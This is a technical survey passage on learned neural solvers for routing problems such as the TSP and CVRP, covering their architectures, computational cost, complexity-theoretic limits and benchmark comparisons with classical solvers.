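LEHD, the solver of Luo and colleagues, is similar but keeps a small encoder. The name stands for "light encoder and heavy decoder". One attention layer runs once per map, and six more run at every step on the first city, the current city and all unvisited ones:

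H⁽⁰⁾ = [W₁h(first), W₂h(current), h(unvisited)]

H⁽ˡ⁾ = AttentionLayer(H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), for l = 1, …, 6

uⱼ = w · hⱼ⁽⁶⁾

Six layers relate each city to the current position and to the other remaining cities before the model computes these scores, so it no longer gets them by comparing one query with fixed keys. The scores still go through a softmax.

Such a network is hard to train by reinforcement learning, because the intermediate results of all these layers must be stored for every step of every tour. On 50-city maps, with equal computing budgets, LEHD had a gap of 5.4% after reinforcement learning and 0.4% after supervised training. Luo and colleagues therefore trained it on a million solved maps and got many examples from each. Any stretch of an optimal tour is the shortest path between its two ends through the cities on it, since a shorter path would also shorten the tour. They cut stretches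 of random length from the solved tours, so the network trained on problems of every size from 4 to 100 cities.

Luo and colleagues argue that this variation in size leads the network to learn features that do not depend on size. The effect has limits, since the first steps on a map of 10,000 cities still involve almost 10,000 unvisited ones. With greedy decoding, LEHD's gap was about 3% on 1,000 cities and 27% on 10,000.

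### What this costs, and how to reduce it

With *m* nodes remaining, an attention layer computes about m² scores. A full tour of *n* nodes therefore requires, per layer:

n² + (n − 1)² + … + 1 ≈ n³/3

For 10,000 nodes, recomputing attention among all the remaining nodes at every step takes about 3 × 10¹¹ scores per layer. If the network encodes the map only once, one encoder layer computes n² = 10⁸ scores, where n is the number of nodes. At each step, the decoder then compares a single query with the remaining nodes twice, first to gather information and then to score them. Each of these two comparisons adds about n²/2 scores over the whole tour, which brings the total to about 2 × 10⁸.

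Measured times can differ much less than these counts. *Boosting Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Large-Scale Vehicle Routing Problems* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEHD took 731 seconds for a tour of 10,000 cities and POMO took 553. One possible reason is that POMO normally builds a separate tour starting from each city, which multiplies its decoder's work by *n*.

The 2025 paper keeps the heavy decoder but makes attention cheaper. Its solver, usually called SIL (for "self-improved learning"), uses the first and the current city as representatives of the whole map. In each layer the two representatives first gather information from all remaining cities, and then every city reads from the two representatives:

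Z ← Z + Attention(Z, H)

H ← H + Attention(H, Z)

Here Z contains the two representatives' vectors and H those of all cities being considered. A small network follows each step. Cities exchange information only through the representatives, so *m* remaining cities require about 4m scores instead of m². A whole tour of *n* cities requires about 2n² scores, roughly as many as encoding the map once.

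SIL built a 10,000-city tour in 21 seconds and a 100,000-city tour in 33 minutes. Ten times as many cities took about a hundred times as long, which matches the formula, while memory use grew only tenfold, to less than a gigabyte. On 10,000 customers, SIL had a gap of 7.6%, compared with 12.0% for a version with full attention, even though passing everything through two vectors would be expected to reduce quality. Training time was limited, so the slower full-attention version may have completed fewer rounds.

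Other remedies direct the network towards nearby nodes, which is where the next stop usually is. Huang and colleagues subtract the logarithm of the distance from the current position when they score location *j*:

uⱼ = 10 · tanh(q·kⱼ/√d − log distⱼ)

Halving the distance adds 0.69 to the number inside the tanh. ICAM, a solver first described in 2024, puts a distance term into the attention layers as well. It strengthens this term as the number of nodes grows, which counteracts the spreading of attention.

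A stricter rule excludes distant nodes altogether. In *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran LEHD on only the 100 unvisited cities nearest to the current one, but the gap on 100,000 cities was 121%. The nearest 100 of 10,000 random points fill a patch about a tenth as wide as the map, and the nearest 100 of 100,000 fill one about a thirtieth as wide. These dense patches differ from the training data, in which points are scattered over the whole map. When Chen and colleagues transformed the coordinates of each patch to resemble a training map, the gap on 100,000 cities fell to 3.2%. L2R, from 2025, replaces the fixed rule with a second network that chooses the candidates.

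The approximate number of attention scores per layer for one complete tour is as follows:

| Method | *n* nodes | 10,000 nodes | 100,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the map once | 2n² | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Re-encode all remaining nodes | n³/3 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Re-encode through two representatives | 2n² | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Re-encode the 100 nearest nodes | 10,000n | 10⁸ | 10⁹ |

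Another approach is to split a large instance into smaller problems. In H-TSP, an upper network picks out small subproblems and a lower network solves them. GLOP and UDC divide the instance into parts, solve the parts with networks suited to small problems, and join the results. Splitting is easiest for the TSP, where any stretch of a tour can be treated as a separate problem. In the CVRP, the way customers are grouped determines which routes are possible, so a bad division can rule out every good solution. Chen and colleagues add that people often have to tune the size of the parts by hand.

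### Rebuilding parts of a finished tour

LEHD learns to find short paths between two fixed ends, so it can also repair a tour that already exists. The procedure, which Luo and colleagues call random re-construct, has four steps:

1. Build a complete tour, for example by greedy decoding.
2. Cut out a stretch of random length and keep its two end cities in place.
3. Let the network build a new path between them through the same cities.
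4. Keep whichever version is shorter, and return to step 2.

The five points from the first section show how this works. The nearest-neighbour tour A–B–C–D–E–A has length 19.71. Suppose the procedure cuts out the stretch E–A–B–C, which has length 14.71. The only other order for its two middle cities is E–B–A–C, which has length 13, and using it gives the optimal tour of length 18. None of the other four stretches of four cities can be improved, so the procedure needs many random cuts.

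This is large neighbourhood search with a learned repair step. Large neighbourhood search is a classical method that repeatedly destroys part of a solution and repairs it. AILS-II does the same with hand-written rules for both steps. In LEHD, the network does the repair, and people wrote the rule for cutting, the rule for accepting a change and the loop around them. The 2023 paper calls the combination "purely learning-based", which is accurate only for the repair.

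The loop accounts for much of the final quality. On 1,000 cities, it cut LEHD's gap from 3.2% to 1.4% after 50 rounds and to 0.7% after 1,000, but the 1,000 rounds raised the time for 128 maps from under two minutes to seven hours. The loop also helps weak networks, because a bad repair wastes time but never lengthens the tour. On maps of the same size, 1,000 rounds cut POMO's gap from 41% to 16%. Sampling 100 tours for each of POMO's starting points, instead of using the loop, raised the gap to 82%, probably because a sampled tour of 1,000 steps contains many random mistakes.

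SIL speeds up the procedure by dividing the tour into stretches of equal length, such as ten stretches of 1,000 cities for a tour of 10,000, and rebuilding them all at once. In a test on 10,000 cities, limiting stretches to 100 cities left a gap of 4.5% after 100 rounds, while a limit of 1,000 reduced it to 2.3%. Raising the limit to 10,000 hardly improved the result and more than tripled the running time.

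The same loop supplies SIL's training labels. The first labels are tours built by random insertion. The network then rebuilds stretches of these tours, keeps the improvements, trains on the improved tours and repeats the process. Each iteration has 100 rounds of rebuilding and 20 training passes. Because no classical solver has to produce good tours, the network can be trained on maps with 100,000 cities, and the training set for that size contains only 100 maps. On 10,000 customers, the self-improved network had a gap of 7.6%, compared with 38% for an otherwise identical network trained on solved instances with 100 customers.

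When a solver rebuilds a single stretch of the tour, that stretch rarely includes both of two cities that are close together on the map but far apart in the tour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Destroy and Repair Using Hyper-Graphs for Routing*, instead remove the links around a cluster of cities, which leaves some isolated cities and some intact stretches. Their solver, DRHG, represents each intact stretch by its two end cities, and whenever the network chooses one end, the tour has to continue from the other. The size of the network's input therefore depends on how many links were removed, not on the total number of cities.

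On 500-city maps, DRHG had a gap of 0.11%, compared with 0.17% for LEHD's rebuilding in the same running time. For the CVRP, DRHG also removes every link to the depot, and it did much worse than LEHD on problems with 1,000 customers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their CVRP design does not yet make full use of the method.

In the CVRP, a solver stores the routes one after another in a list, so a stretch can cover only routes that are neighbours in that list. *MTL-KD* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shuffles the routes before each cut. This does not change the solution, but over many rounds it lets the network exchange customers between any two routes.

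### Scoring all links at once

In a second family of solvers, the network scores every possible link between cities instead of building a tour one city at a time. Each score, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the link is to belong to a good tour. For n cities, the scores form an n × n table, often called a heatmap. An early version from 2019 computed the table in one pass.

DIFUSCO (2023) uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It represents a tour as a table with a 1 for each link the tour uses and a 0 for every other link. Training adds random noise to the tables of optimal tours, and the network learns to recover the originals. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps, so later decisions can depend on earlier ones. Fast T2T (2024) trains the network to go from any noise level directly to a clean solution, which takes fewer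 steps. GenSCO (2025) disturbs a finished solution and regenerates it with the diffusion model, as one step of a search.

Davidovitch and colleagues describe a recent variant that hides links instead of adding noise. The network fills in some of the hidden links at each pass until the tour is complete. The solver can then hide part of that tour again and have the network fill it in, which is also a destroy-and-repair loop.

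The number of passes does not have to grow with the number of cities. Fifty passes over a map of 10,000 cities would require about 5 × 10⁹ scores per layer, far fewer than re-encoding at every stop would.

The scores alone do not make a tour. If six cities form two groups of three, the six links within the groups may well have the highest scores, but together they make two separate triangles. Further code has to turn the table into a valid tour, usually in one of these ways:

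- A greedy decoder sorts all links by score and adds them in that order. It skips any link that would give a city a third connection or close a loop too early.
- A node-walk decoder starts at one city and repeatedly moves to an unvisited one, with probabilities taken from the current city's row of the table.
- A tree search tries out many exchanges of links and uses the scores to decide which to try first.

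Most diffusion solvers then improve the tour with 2-opt, so their published results depend partly on a classical heuristic. Most of these methods handle only the TSP because their decoders do not check vehicle capacities, and adding such checks requires a new decoder.

Diffusion solvers normally learn from optimal tours, which are scarce for large maps. Davidovitch and colleagues train their solver, ResizeCO, on small solved maps first, then continue with reinforcement learning on large unsolved ones. ResizeCO compares each tour's length with the average for a group of tours on the same map, much as POMO does. It measures the lengths after 2-opt, so training favours tours that are short once repaired. The method requires the probability of each tour. Unlike a greedy decoder, a node-walk decoder provides this, as the product of its step probabilities.

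### One model for many routing problems

The solvers described so far need separate training for each kind of problem. A newer group of models covers many variants with one set of parameters. The standard test adds four optional rules to the CVRP: vehicles end their routes at the last customer (open routes), customers accept visits only at certain times (time windows), some customers return goods instead of receiving them (backhauls), and each route has a maximum length. Each rule can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 variants. The network receives the data for all four rules, and the mask enforces those that apply.

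MVMoE, from 2024, trains on six of the 16 variants. Some of its layers contain several small parallel networks, called experts, and a learned switch selects which of them process each input. The other ten variants test whether the model can combine rules that appeared in training only separately or in other combinations.

MVMoE's performance on variants it was not trained on depends on which rules they combine. Huang and colleagues tested ten such variants with 100 customers and measured the gaps against OR-Tools. Four of them add a maximum route length to a trained variant, and MVMoE's gaps on these were between 1.3% and 3.9%. But this limit has little effect on the solutions. Zheng and colleagues found that it lengthened the best known CVRP solutions by only 0.3% on average. The other six variants combine backhauls with open routes, time windows or both, and the gaps on these were between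 7% and 10%. These models can therefore handle new combinations of familiar rules, but their solutions are clearly worse when the rules interact. None of the ten variants includes a rule that was absent from training.

The usual way to handle a new kind of rule is to add to the network and train again. RouteFinder adds small adapter layers and retrains briefly. GOAL uses one shared network with a separate adapter for each problem, and it extends beyond the CVRP family to problems such as orienteering. Ba and colleagues list URS (2025) as able to solve more than 100 routing variants with a single model.

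Models that cover many variants have so far been hard to scale to large instances. Most encode the map once and train on at most 100 customers. They use reinforcement learning because no one has optimal labels for 16 variants. To work without such labels, Zheng and colleagues first use reinforcement learning to train six POMO models, one per variant. They then train a single heavy-decoder network to reproduce those models' probabilities at each step. This network has been tested on up to 1,000 customers.

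*Scale-Net*, by Liu, Cao and colleagues, instead reduces the computation in the encoder. Each level of the network scores the nodes and passes only the most important ones to the next level, so most attention layers process a small subset of the nodes. The information then flows back to all nodes. The model trains first on small instances and then on larger ones, with up to 3,000 customers. Its performance still depends on the instance size used in this second stage. On CVRP instances with 3,000 customers, a version trained further on 1,000 customers produced routes 10.7% longer than those of OR-Tools, while one trained further on 3,000 produced routes 1.1% shorter.

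## What theory allows a learned solver to achieve

A trained network is an algorithm, so the limits of complexity theory apply to it. The solvers described so far compute at most about n³/3 attention scores per layer for a tour of *n* cities, so they run in polynomial time. If one of them found the shortest tour on every map, P would equal NP. Longer training cannot change this, because the finished network has fixed parameters and still runs in polynomial time.

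Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that theorists had long considered a warm-up for P versus NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Building a tour one city at a time doesn't make the worst case easier. A rule that always picked the right next city would produce a shortest tour of *n* cities after *n* uses, so a single choice can be as hard as the whole problem. With extra constraints, even finding a valid plan can be hard. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, some rules are quick to check on a finished sequence, but no polynomial-time model that writes sequences item by item can produce all the valid ones and no others. Time windows cause the same difficulty in routing.

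The limits above apply to solving every instance exactly. A solver could be optimal on almost every map and slightly off on the rest without contradicting P ≠ NP. Limits on the size of the error need separate proofs. For distances required only to obey the triangle inequality, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) proves that guaranteeing a gap below 1/110, or 0.9%, is NP-hard. The best guarantee it cites for a polynomial-time algorithm is a gap just under 50%. A learned solver with an average gap of 0.5% on some benchmark does not contradict the hardness result, because a low average does not guarantee a low gap on every instance.

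### Random points are a mild test

Papers on learned solvers mostly test on points scattered uniformly at random in a square. Such maps are far more predictable than maps in general. With *n* points in a square of side 1, neighbouring points are roughly 1/√n apart, and a tour has *n* links, so its length should be proportional to √n. Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved this in 1959. With probability one, the optimal length Lₙ satisfies:

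Lₙ/√n → β as n → ∞

The exact value of β is unknown. Dong and Cao (2026), in *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant*, prove that it lies between 0.6421 and 0.8810, and they cite numerical studies that estimate it at about 0.7124. For 10,000 points, the numerical estimate gives a tour length of about 71.

Real maps have edges, where points have neighbours on only one side, and this makes tours slightly longer. A formula fitted to thousands of optimal tours, from the web page *Data for TSP Constant*, takes account of this:

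Lₙ/√n ≈ 0.7120 + 0.588/√n + 0.569/n

For 100 cities the formula gives a tour length of 7.77, the same as the optimum that Bello and colleagues reported for their test maps. For 10,000 cities it gives 71.8, although the fit used maps of at most 1,000 cities. Joining the opposite edges of the square removes the boundary, and the middle term almost disappears.

Individual maps also differ very little from this average. Steele (1992) explains in *Probability and Problems in Euclidean Combinatorial Optimization* that the variance of the optimal length stays bounded as the number of points grows. Since the length grows with √n, the relative differences between maps shrink towards zero, so one can predict the optimal length for a large random map quite accurately without looking at it. Exact solvers benefit from similar regularity, because their basic lower bound also follows a √n law on random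 points, as *Probabilistic Analysis of the Held and Karp Lower Bound* proves. With a fitted constant of 0.708, that bound is about 0.6% below the optimum.

Knowing the length of the shortest tour is not the same as having a tour. But Karp (1977), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Partitioning Algorithms for the Traveling-Salesman Problem in the Plane*, showed that good tours through random points are easy to find too:

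1. Divide the map into small regions with about *t* cities each.
2. Find the shortest tour within each region.
3. Join these small tours into one.

An example with 10,000 cities and a 10 × 10 grid, so that *t* is about 100, shows why this works. The grid has nine horizontal and nine vertical dividing lines, with a total length of 18. Cutting the optimal tour wherever it crosses a line and reconnecting the pieces along the lines produces a separate tour in each region and adds at most a fixed multiple of 18 to the length. If *t* is about 400, a 5 × 5 grid is enough, and its lines have a total length of 8. In general, the lines measure about 2√(n/t) and the tour measures about 0.71√n, so the relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

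An exact method takes about t²2ᵗ steps for *t* cities. There are n/t regions, so the total is about n·t·2ᵗ steps, which is proportional to *n* when *t* is fixed. If *t* grows like the logarithm of *n*, the total remains polynomial and the error tends to zero. Steele therefore calls the TSP "perfectly tractable" for uniformly random points, meaning that a simple polynomial-time algorithm gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum with a probability that approaches one as the number of cities grows.

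A small gap on random points is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to solve routing problems. A network could achieve it by learning what short paths look like in small patches of evenly scattered points. That skill helps little on a map where the main difficulty is choosing the order in which to visit several distant clusters, and learned solvers do get worse on unfamiliar kinds of map. The theorems show only that local patterns would be enough, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network relies on them. A good result on random points is still not trivial, since the nearest-neighbour rule also works locally and its tours are about 25% longer than optimal.

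Clusters alone do not make a map hard for classical methods. The √n law extends to any fixed density *f* of points, with β multiplied by the integral of √f over the map. If all the cities are spread evenly over one quarter of the square, *f* is 4 there, the integral is √4 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the tour is half as long as when they cover the whole square. Tour length is as predictable on large maps drawn from such a density as on uniform ones, but a network trained only on uniform maps has had no clustered examples to learn from.

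### Arora's scheme for every map in the plane

Karp's guarantee depends on the points being random. In 1996 Sanjeev Arora found a polynomial-time approximation scheme that works for any set of points in the plane, meaning that for every ε > 0, it finds in polynomial time a tour at most 1 + ε times the optimal length.

Arora describes the algorithm in *Approximation schemes for NP-hard geometric optimization problems*. It places a large square around the points at a randomly shifted position and repeatedly cuts each square into four until none contains more than one point. Each dividing line has a limited number of evenly spaced crossing points, called portals, and the algorithm considers only tours that cross lines at portals. For each small square, a table stores the shortest paths through the points inside for each way of entering and leaving the square. Combining the tables of four squares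 gives the table of the larger square that contains them. Unlike Karp's method, which treats the regions as independent, this one lets the tour pass back and forth between them a limited number of times.

Moving a crossing to the nearest portal lengthens the tour, but on average only slightly. Let the large square have side L, measured in units of the finest grid. The lines that make the *i*-th round of cuts have portals L/(m·2ⁱ) apart, where *m* sets their density. The coarsest lines thus have the widest spacing. But because of the random shift, any particular grid line belongs to round *i* with a probability of only 2ⁱ/L. Multiplying the two gives an expected detour of 1/m for each round. There are log₂L rounds, and a link of length *d* crosses at most 2d grid lines, so:

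expected extra length ≤ (2 log₂L / m) × optimal length

Choosing *m* in proportion to (log n)/ε keeps the extra length below a fraction ε with probability at least one half, and repeating the procedure with new shifts raises that probability.

Complexity theory therefore allows a polynomial-time solver, learned or otherwise, to have a gap below 1% on every map in the plane. The computing time can still be enormous. The scheme in *A Linear Time Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP* (Mömke and Zhou, 2024) takes time proportional to *n*, but the constant factor is exponential in 1/ε. Under Gap-ETH, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm can do much better. Arora notes that the method in the survey is not competitive in practice with existing TSP heuristics.

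These guarantees are for the TSP. Vehicle capacities complicate any division into regions, because customers in different regions may share a vehicle. For many other optimisation problems, theory allows much less. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a group of problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method.

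### Can training data contain the hard cases?

A polynomial-time solver with small errors may exist but be impossible to train if no one can produce suitable examples. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, argue that this is true of NP-hard problems. Their proof deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a map has a tour shorter than 8. It considers a program that uses random bits to generate such questions with correct answers and always finishes in polynomial time.

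When the program produces a question and its answer, the random bits it used are a short proof of that answer, because anyone can rerun the program with the same bits and check that the question and answer match. This holds whether the answer is "yes" or "no", so the generated questions are in the class NP ∩ coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists believe, no NP-hard problem is in that class, and the generated questions must form an easier problem than the original.

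In the TSP, a tour within a given length proves that one exists, but there is no known general way to prove briefly that none exists. A training-data generator can avoid this difficulty by placing all cities on a circle, where the shortest tour follows the circle. This provides labels without a solver, but a network trained on them learns only to visit cities in order around a circle.

Problems thought to be easier than NP-hard ones can still be hard for a learned model. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can easily write such a document by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. Factoring is in NP ∩ coNP, and the paper, like much of cryptography, assumes that it is hard.

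Yehuda and colleagues also experimented with a database problem, deciding whether the results of one query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 more from each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. A recurrent network trained on such data was 94.2% accurate on new pairs made the same way. Its accuracy fell on two test sets that the theorem prover had labelled directly. On one of these, always answering "no" would have been more than 90% accurate. The network had learned features of how the data was generated, and testing it on data generated the same way had hidden this.

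The theorem covers less of routing than the paper's title might suggest. The proof does not cover training on Concorde's optimal tours, because Concorde is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Concorde is fast enough to label a million 100-city maps, although Yehuda and colleagues object that such labelling takes too long. They also extend their conclusion to approximate solving, which the proof does not establish. Arora's scheme is a counterexample for cities in the plane, at least in theory, because it lets a program generate any map and label it in polynomial time with a tour within 1% of the optimum.

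The argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, as Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge, because this method needs maps but no answers, and a simple program can generate every possible map. But the trained network is still subject to the limits of polynomial time, and its training maps are usually random points, which are easy for the reasons Karp gave. This bias comes from the researchers' choice of maps, not from the theorem, so training on harder maps might remove it, though the network would not be guaranteed to find good tours to learn from. Researchers also still need labels to test the network, because measuring a gap requires a reference solution.

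### Depth and extra output steps

A single pass through a transformer is much more restricted than a polynomial-time algorithm. Each layer does a great deal of work in parallel, but the number of layers that can build on one another's results is fixed, whether the map has 20 cities or 20,000.

Theorists compare transformers with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can count. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place a transformer without extra output steps inside TC⁰. These results depend on idealised forms of attention and on how precisely the network stores numbers. Theorists believe that many polynomial-time problems lie outside TC⁰, especially those in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

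A language model can get around the limit by writing intermediate results and reading them back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate its power to the number of these extra steps. Together with results from the survey and from *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), this gives the following picture for an input of length *n*:

| Extra output steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
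|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems solvable with very little working memory |
| Proportional to *n* | Every function computable in linear time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs typically have the transformer simulate a simple computer. Each output records one change to the computer's state or memory, and the next pass reads the record and computes the next change. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments on three step-by-step problems in which, consistent with the theory, transformers could compute the right answers only with intermediate steps.

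A network that can represent an algorithm may still fail to learn it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their positive results do not show that a transformer will learn to use its extra steps well. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) studies learning directly in idealised networks of infinite width. If such a network learns a combinatorial task in a way that carries over to all sizes, the task must have a heuristic whose running time grows no faster than roughly the cube of the instance size.

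### When every output is part of the tour

The theorems behind the table assume that a model can write any intermediate output and discard it before giving the answer. A routing network can output only unvisited cities, and each one becomes a permanent part of the tour, so choosing a city to record an intermediate result would usually make the tour longer. The third row therefore doesn't apply to a network that builds a tour of *n* cities, even though it produces *n* outputs.

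Generating a tour step by step still helps when the computation proceeds in the same order as the tour. To follow the nearest-neighbour rule, for example, a network only has to find the closest unvisited city at each step, and the partial tour records the cities already visited. Producing the whole tour in a single pass looks much harder, because each choice depends on all earlier ones.

Building a tour one city at a time does not help a construction network plan ahead, because the network has to choose the first city after a fixed number of layers. A person could instead draft a whole tour, improve it with a hundred 2-opt moves, and only then choose the first city. BQ and LEHD do more work at each step than the attention model, but their number of layers per choice is also fixed. All three also ignore the order of the cities already visited, so they cannot use that order to store intermediate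 results.

The layers of these networks are similar to those covered by the TC⁰ results, which suggests that the results apply here too. If so, each choice of a next city is a TC⁰ computation, and the network cannot make a choice that requires a longer chain of dependent steps. The claim that good routing requires such choices is an inference. On random points, a shallow computation may be enough for a small gap because nearby cities contain most of the relevant information. The theorems do not give a minimum gap for a network without scratch space.

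Rebuilding a finished tour partly removes the restriction. In the loops that LEHD and SIL use, later rounds can read and change the current tour, so the chain of dependent steps grows with the number of rounds. But the tour must stay valid, and the loop rejects changes that make it longer, so it is a poor place to store intermediate work. Sampling more tours from the same network does not lengthen the chain, because the samples do not build on one another. Diffusion solvers come closer to having scratch space, since they discard their intermediate tables of links. But if the number of passes is fixed at 50 regardless of map size, the total depth is fixed, and in theory the solver is still limited to TC⁰ until a decoder or 2-opt takes over.

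## Routing benchmarks: random points against real and competition instances

Small optimality gaps are theoretically possible for any set of points in the plane, and there are theoretical reasons why they are easy to reach when the points are random. How large the gaps of trained networks are on other sets of points can only be determined by testing. Published results differ widely, mainly because researchers have used different instances, classical solvers and time limits.

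### The strongest claims for learned solvers

On 100 random cities, the best learned solvers find practically optimal tours. Ba and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.0003% for GenSCO, the diffusion solver that disturbs and regenerates finished tours, and the same gap for DRHG, which rebuilds clusters of cities. LEHD had a gap of 0.002% after 1,000 rounds of rebuilding. GenSCO took two minutes for the whole test set, LKH-3 took eleven minutes, and DRHG took seven hours.

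These results leave almost no room for improvement, but such small instances are also easy for classical solvers. In *Elite Pattern Reinforcement for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Li, Lin and colleagues use solutions from HGS and LKH-3 to guide the training of a network, and they observe that about one second per instance is enough to get good solutions.

Luo and colleagues make the boldest claim about large instances. They compared SIL, their self-improving solver, with HGS on random CVRP instances. SIL started from a solution built by random insertion and ran 1,000 rounds of rebuilding. The times below are for one instance.

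| Customers | HGS time | SIL time | SIL's total distance relative to HGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | +2.72% |
| 5,000 | 2 hours | 9 minutes | +1.19% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 15 minutes | −0.66% |
| 50,000 | 8 hours | 1 hour | −1.83% |
| 100,000 | 24 hours | 2.2 hours | −2.55% |

With 100,000 customers, even a single 33-minute greedy pass of SIL gave slightly shorter routes than HGS found in a day. Luo and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no learned method had significantly outperformed a specialised solver on large routing instances before. SIL did not beat LKH-3 on the TSP, where its tours were 0.38% longer for 1,000 cities and 2.45% longer for 100,000.

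The test conditions suited the network. Each instance size had its own version of SIL, trained on the same kind of random map as the test instances. Each size above 1,000 had only 16 test instances. The routes were also unusually long. Demands averaged 5 units, and vehicle capacity rose from 250 units on the smallest instances to 2,000 on the largest, so the number of customers a full vehicle served rose from about 50 to about 400.

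Luo and colleagues also tested SIL on library instances with more than 1,000 nodes. Its average gap was 2.6% on 33 instances from TSPLIB, the standard TSP collection, and 9.6% on 14 from CVRPLIB, its counterpart for vehicle routing. The average gap was 11.2% on the CVRPLIB instances with more than 7,000 customers. The comparison included only learned solvers, so it did not show whether HGS would also have done badly on these instances.

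### The same networks under two protocols

Ba and colleagues answered that question in their February 2026 survey. They took published networks without retraining them and tested them in two ways.

As is usual in papers on learned solvers, the first protocol uses random TSP maps with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cities and takes LKH-3's tours as the reference. Each network runs with the settings recommended in its paper, and only on the sizes reported there. On 10,000 cities, DRHG had the smallest gap to LKH-3, 1.80%, and took about an hour for the test set. SIL with rebuilding reached 1.82% but took five hours. The best greedy result was SIL's 4.06%, in six minutes. LKH-3 took 49 minutes. Every construction network that ran on this size beat random insertion (14.0%) and nearest neighbour (23.9%).

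The second protocol uses library instances with up to 100,000 nodes. The TSP set has 228 instances: 98 circuit layouts, 81 from TSPLIB, 27 maps of the towns in a country, and 22 computer-generated maps with clustered cities. The CVRP set has 110 instances from CVRPLIB. Each network has to solve all of them with a single set of parameters. If a network had several published versions, Ba and colleagues reported the one that solved the most instances, breaking ties by average gap.

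Ba and colleagues required construction networks to decode greedily and ruled out beam search, flipped and rotated copies of the map, further training on the test instance and, in general, 2-opt. Improvement networks could run for the largest number of rounds in their original settings. The classical solvers got a time limit of n/3 seconds for *n* nodes, or about five and a half minutes for 1,000 customers. A network failed on an instance if it ran out of memory, took over ten hours or produced a gap above 100%.

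The table gives average gaps on the TSP. The three middle columns divide the library maps by size, and a dash means the solver's developers had reported no result for 10,000 random cities.

| Solver | 10,000 random cities | Library, under 1,000 | Library, 1,000 to 10,000 | Library, 10,000 or more | All library maps | Solved, of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | reference | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 228 |
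| DRHG | 1.80% | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% | 1.71% | 228 |
| SIL, rebuilding | 1.82% | 0.80% | 2.58% | 4.55% | 2.47% | 228 |
| L2R | 4.82% | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% | 8.06% | 228 |
| SIL, greedy | 4.06% | 8.64% | 9.83% | 11.11% | 9.75% | 228 |
| BQ | – | 5.00% | 19.03% | 52.00% | 14.02% | 164 |
| Random insertion | 13.97% | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% | 14.12% | 228 |
| LEHD, greedy | – | 4.85% | 20.13% | 49.35% | 16.19% | 186 |
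| Nearest neighbour | 23.86% | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% | 25.88% | 228 |
| GenSCO | – | 14.56% | 35.46% | 35.17% | 28.21% | 197 |

The two simple rules had about the same gaps on library maps as on random ones, so the library maps are not much harder in general. The networks did worse on them because they differ from the training data. BQ and LEHD, both trained on random 100-city maps, beat random insertion on library maps with fewer than 1,000 cities but fell behind it on larger ones. GenSCO was nearly perfect on random 100-city maps but did worse than nearest neighbour overall on the library maps, although it also had to run without its usual 2-opt step.

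BQ solved only 4 of the 50 largest maps, with an average gap of 52% on those 4. Its overall gap of 14.02% looks marginally better than random insertion's 14.12% because the averages leave out unsolved maps. NeuOpt, a network that learns which links to exchange, solved 46 of the 228 maps, all small. The networks that solved every TSP map all limit how much of the map they process at once.

DRHG is the best of the learned solvers here, and its 0.10% gap on small maps is close to LKH-3's. But it took an average of 13 minutes on these maps, while LKH-3 reached its best tour in 8 seconds. On medium-sized maps, DRHG took 48 minutes and LKH-3 took about 10. On the largest maps, LKH-3 ran for about four hours and DRHG for 50 minutes, so LKH-3's lead there may come partly from the longer run. With a shorter initial phase, LKH-3 took three hours and had a gap of 0.05%.

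### Two baselines on the largest CVRP instances

Ba and colleagues ran both HGS, the usual baseline, and AILS-II on the 110 CVRP instances.

| Solver | Under 1,000 customers (99 instances) | 1,000 to 10,000 (5 instances) | 10,000 or more (6 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGS | 0.29% | 3.59% | 7.86% |
| AILS-II | 0.57% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| SIL, rebuilding | 21.38% | 8.28% | 7.40% |
| LEHD, rebuilding | 3.58% | 11.73% | 21.98% (2 solved) |
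| ReLD, greedy | 4.10% | 10.22% | 11.27% (3 solved) |
| L2R | 8.16% | 11.62% | 11.08% |
| Nearest neighbour | 21.17% | 15.18% | 11.80% |

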